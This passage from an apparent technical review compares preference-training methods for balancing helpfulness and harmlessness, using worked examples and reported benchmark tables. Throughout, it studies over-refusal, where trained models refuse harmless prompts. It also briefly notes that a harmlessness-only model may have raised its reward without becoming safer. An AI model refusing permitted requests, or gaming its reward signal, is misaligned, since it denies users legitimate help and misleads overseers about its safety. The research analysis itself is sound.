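Self-play doesn't always find this reversal. Every annotator scores a response 0.5 when it is compared with itself, so against an opponent that always answers F, F scores 0.5 and P only 0.3. Always answering F is therefore stable, and so is always answering P. Without a KL penalty, the outcome depends on where training starts. If F and P are the only responses, the reference policy gives them equal probability and β = 0.1, there is a single equilibrium, in which the policy answers P about 94% of the time.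 This fits a theorem by Horwitz and colleagues, who prove that risk-adjusted training converges if the KL penalty is strong enough to outweigh the distortion from the risk measure.

Other objectives measure harm directly. A weighted sum subtracts w times the probability of harm from the win rate. With win rates measured against P, F scores 0.6 − 0.20w and P scores 0.5 − 0.02w, so the choice switches from F to P once w exceeds about 0.56, and to N only once w exceeds 15. If F's lead over P doubled to 0.2, the first threshold would double to about 1.1, because a weighted sum lets extra helpfulness offset harm. A ban on F would apply regardless of its lead, and a limit on average harm would still permit the same share of F.

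| Objective, without a KL penalty | Choice | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | F | 20% |
| Risk over opponents | F | 20% |
| Risk over annotators | P or F, depending on the start | 2% or 20% |
| Win rate minus w × harm | F, then P above w = 0.56, then N above w = 15 | 20%, 2% or 0% |
| Average harm of at most 5% | F one time in six, otherwise P | 5% |
| Ban on F as an unsafe kind of answer | P | 2% |
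| Harmlessness alone | N | 0% |

Applying a risk measure to harm, as RAD does, differs from limiting average harm only when harms vary in severity. If harm is recorded only as yes or no, CVaR over the worst tenth is ten times the average, up to a maximum of 1, so limiting it just sets a stricter limit on average harm. With graded harm scores, the choice of weighting can affect helpfulness. Of the seven weightings that Chittepu and colleagues tested, three, including CVaR, won less often than Safe RLHF on helpfulness, while the other four, including equal weights, roughly matched it.

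### Which labels reach the objective

Safety labels apply to individual responses, so a ban on unsafe responses should remove only the harmful fifth of the F answers. A model can follow the ban this precisely only if it can tell those answers from the rest.

Suppose the model can't treat harmful and harmless versions of an answer as different responses, and the training data compare only F and P. If F wins 60% of the comparisons, ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives F and P equal probability would answer F 98% of the time. SafeDPO makes P the winner whenever F is harmful and P is not, which reduces F's share of wins to 49% and its probability to 39%. SafeDPO also uses a margin of 10 to keep the gradient large, which lowers F's probability further, to about 0.5%. In theory the margin leaves the ideal policy unchanged, but only if the model can distinguish harmful versions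 of an answer from harmless ones. Because this model can't, the margin suppresses the harmless versions of F too.

This predicts over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that look dangerous. *DOG-DPO* (2026) points out that a model that refuses everything has a low attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe answer), so tests have to measure over-refusal separately.

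Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, measured safety and helpfulness for several methods. They fine-tuned eight open-weight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on general instructions, then trained them on about 27,000 PKU-SafeRLHF examples. Their DPO pairs always ranked the safe response above the unsafe one, so the objective did not use the helpfulness judgements. The table averages their results over the eight models. OR-Bench, like XSTest, consists of harmless prompts that sound risky, and a language model scored the AlpacaEval answers from 1 to 5.

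| Method | Attack success, HarmBench | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench | Helpfulness, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction fine-tuning only | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.30 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

DPO comes closest to rewarding harmlessness alone, and it refuses harmless prompts most often. SafeDPO has about the same attack success rate but refuses fewer harmless prompts, as one would expect from a method that also uses helpfulness comparisons between safe responses. Its low helpfulness score on AlpacaEval needs an explanation other than refusals, because that benchmark consists of ordinary requests. On Gemma 2 the score fell to 2.13, so some of SafeDPO's apparent safety may come from answers too poor to be harmful.

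Suan, the method that Cherednichenko and Klypa propose, uses a margin with the opposite sign. SafeDPO's margin keeps training on pairs that the model already orders correctly, whereas Suan's reduces their influence on training sooner. Suan also separately penalises moving each response's probability away from the reference policy. Its results fit the explanation above, but the comparison favours Suan because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose its settings using AlpacaEval, XSTest and a third benchmark that they also report, while the other methods ran with the default settings from their papers.

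### How far training moves the model

Two methods can prefer the same answer and still produce different models if one of them moves further from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy answers F 90% of the time, P 9% and N 1%, and the objective is the win rate minus twice the probability of harm. P is the best answer under this objective, but the trained policy depends on β:

| β | F | P | N | Average harm |
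|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 57% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2% |

A harmful model can therefore result from an objective that puts enough weight on harm but barely lets training act on it.

IPO's results in the previous table look like an example of this. Its loss has a fixed target, so training stops earlier than with DPO. The IPO models refused few harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of the harmful ones. They may simply resemble DPO models from earlier in training, in which case IPO's trade-off would be no better than DPO's.

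The BFPO experiments by Zhang and colleagues produced the opposite ranking. When both methods were trained on helpfulness and safety data together, IPO's answers to harmful prompts were far safer than DPO's. The labels can explain the reversal. A loss without a stopping point, such as DPO's, pushes the model further towards whatever the labels favour, which is refusal when they cover only safety but can include compliance when they also cover helpfulness.

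Changing β doesn't reliably limit this movement in DPO. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Llama 3.1 8B with several values of β and found that a higher β didn't predictably keep DPO or SafeDPO closer to the reference policy. At β = 0.01, DPO's answers became so poor that its attack success rate was uninformative. One likely reason is that DPO has no stopping point when labels are unanimous, as they are for pairs of safe and unsafe responses.

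### Over-refusal with correct labels

Adding harmless look-alike prompts to the training data, with helpful answers as the target, seems an obvious remedy. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied why models may still refuse such prompts. For a harmless prompt x, they define a refusal margin:

m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x).

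A training step of size η on harmful prompts changes this margin by approximately

η⟨g_refuse − g_help, g_harm⟩.

Here g_harm is the combined gradient from the harmful prompts, g_refuse is the gradient that would teach the model to refuse x, and g_help is the gradient that would teach it to answer x. The angle brackets measure how much two gradients point in the same direction. If g_harm is more similar to g_refuse than to g_help, learning to refuse harmful prompts also makes the model more likely to refuse x.

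In Llama 2 7B Chat, harmful prompts produced gradients so similar to one another that they accumulated along a few directions, while gradients from harmless prompts were more scattered. The model's internal representations of harmful and look-alike prompts were easy to distinguish at layer 13 but overlapped more and more in later layers.

The proposed method, GOAL, finds the main directions of the harmful gradients and removes them from the updates for look-alike prompts. A second loss pushes harmful and look-alike prompts apart in the model's final layer. The paper reports relative improvements over the next-best method of up to 14% on over-refusal and 1.2% on safety. However, GOAL deliberately leaves the gradients from harmful prompts unchanged, so the pull described by the formula remains. Removing the harmful directions only stops updates on look-alike prompts from adding to that pull,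 and the second loss may account for part of the improvement.

Over-refusal can also affect requests that don't look dangerous. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested reasoning models on 500 ordinary requests from the Alpaca instruction dataset. A safety method called R2D made the models refuse more harmful requests, but it often made them refuse many more ordinary ones too. The paper's own method balanced safety and helpfulness better, though models trained with it still refused some harmless requests.

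### When improving one goal worsens the other

A weighted sum can also produce a poor training step when both kinds of label are available. For example, in a model with two parameters, the direction that most improves helpfulness might be (4, 0) and the direction that most improves safety might be (−1, 1). A small step changes performance on each goal in proportion to the step's dot product with that goal's direction. Averaging the two directions with equal weight gives the step (1.5, 0.5), which improves helpfulness by 6 but worsens safety by 1. The step (1, 2) would improve both, helpfulness by 4 and safety by 1.

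*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, a method that looks for steps of the second kind. RACO gives each goal its own DPO loss and adapts an earlier algorithm called conflict-averse gradient descent. The algorithm searches within a set distance of the weighted average for the step with the best result on whichever goal benefits least. In the example, if that distance is half the length of the average, the chosen step is about (0.94, 1.06), which improves helpfulness by 3.8 and safety by 0.1. RACO also caps each goal's share of the correction at the weight the developer gave it, because the correction could otherwise favour the less important goal too strongly.

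Labels for different objectives can often conflict. In 60% of the 92,858 pairs in a dataset of Reddit summaries, the quality and conciseness labels conflicted because the better summary was also the longer one. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, every method improved the quality measure for Llama 3.1 8B, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

The safety results are more mixed. RACO was compared with two other methods on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, using four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. GPT-5.1 judged the answers, with instructions to put harmlessness first. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons. With a weight of 0.2, its win rate fell below 50% against at least one of the other methods on two of the four models, with a low of 43%. The published percentages are consistent with a test of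 83 prompts, which would give each a standard error of about 5 points.

Chen and colleagues explain the weaker results by noting that, at high weights on harmlessness, RACO lost a little harmlessness but gained much more helpfulness. Many developers would welcome that trade-off, but a developer who set the weight to 0.8 because safety mattered most might not. The same weight evidently doesn't produce the same balance in different methods.

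The convergence theorem shows that any point RACO converges to is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss. RACO therefore changes the path training takes but not how the objective weighs harm. In a large network, a different path can lead to a better stopping point.

### A game between goals

The players in preference games are usually policies. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) instead treat each goal as a player in a cooperative game. They argue that methods which avoid every conflict between goals can get stuck, because reaching a better policy sometimes requires doing worse on one goal for a while. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), allows these temporary losses.

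For every token, PLC estimates each goal's advantage, which measures how much better the token is for that goal than expected. Suppose a token is bad for goal k but the other goals have a positive combined advantage S. PLC multiplies the penalty from goal k by

2σ(−S/τ),

where τ is a temperature setting here, not a level of risk aversion. The factor equals 1 when S is zero and approaches zero as S grows.

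The factor depends on how much the other goals gain but not on how much goal k loses, which is a serious weakness if goal k is harmlessness. Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 for helpfulness and −10 for harmlessness, with equal weights. An ordinary weighted sum gives −4.5, which discourages the token. At τ = 0.05, one of the better settings in the paper's tests, PLC removes almost all of the harmlessness penalty and gives +0.5, which encourages the token. Tan and colleagues prove that this leniency disappears as training converges, but acknowledge that it might last a long time when the training signal is noisy.

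They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Anthropic's dialogue data with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows scores from DeepSeek-V3.2, an outside judge, and from the reward models used in training. Rewarded Soups, covered in the section on constraints, averages model parameters. RiC puts the desired rewards in the prompt, and GAPO looks for training steps that improve performance on every goal. The original table appears to swap the labels of the two single-goal models, so the labels here follow the scores.

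| Method | Judge: helpful | Judge: harmless | Reward: helpful | Reward: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 3.57 | 8.71 | −0.35 | 1.12 |
| Helpfulness only | 5.79 | 8.47 | 1.91 | −1.23 |
| Rewarded Soups | 4.03 | 8.33 | −0.68 | −0.09 |
| RiC | 4.41 | 8.56 | 1.42 | −0.10 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 1.72 | −0.33 |
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 1.93 | 0.18 |

According to the judge, PLC is nearly as helpful as the model trained only for helpfulness and more harmless than the one trained only for harmlessness. The reward models' scores, unlike the judge's, show a conflict between the two goals, with PLC's harmlessness reward at 0.18, far below the harmlessness-only model's 1.12. The harmlessness-only model may have learned to raise its reward in ways that don't make its answers safer. If so, its judge score would understate how safe a model well trained for harmlessness alone could be.

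### Improving both goals at once

Better training can make an inefficient model both safer and more helpful, but results like PLC's don't show that every trade-off between the two comes from poor training. Suppose a starting model gives a careless answer that is harmful 15% of the time and beats P in only 30% of comparisons. Replacing that answer with P improves both safety and helpfulness. Once the model answers P, however, moving to F raises the win rate by 10 points but adds 18 points of harm, while moving to N removes the last 2 points of harm but lowers the win rate by 30 points.

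Chittepu and colleagues compared Safe RLHF's responses with those of the model before preference training. The cost model rated the Safe RLHF response safe 96% of the time when the reward model rated it as more helpful, but only 61% of the time when it was the less helpful one. On most prompts, more helpful answers were probably also safer.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) gives a clear example of improvement from a poor starting point. It compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B on XSTest and on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. ORPO is a preference method that combines supervised fine-tuning and pairwise comparisons in one loss.

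| Training | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% |

ORPO refuses almost six times as many harmless prompts as the base model, but it would appear to avoid the trade-off if a paper compared it only with supervised fine-tuning, which it beats by a wide margin on both measures. Suan likewise improved on instruction fine-tuning in both attack success and AlpacaEval score, yet its refusal rate on XSTest rose from 4.2% to 7.4%. DPO and SafeDPO reduced attack success further, but refused at least twice as many harmless prompts as Suan.
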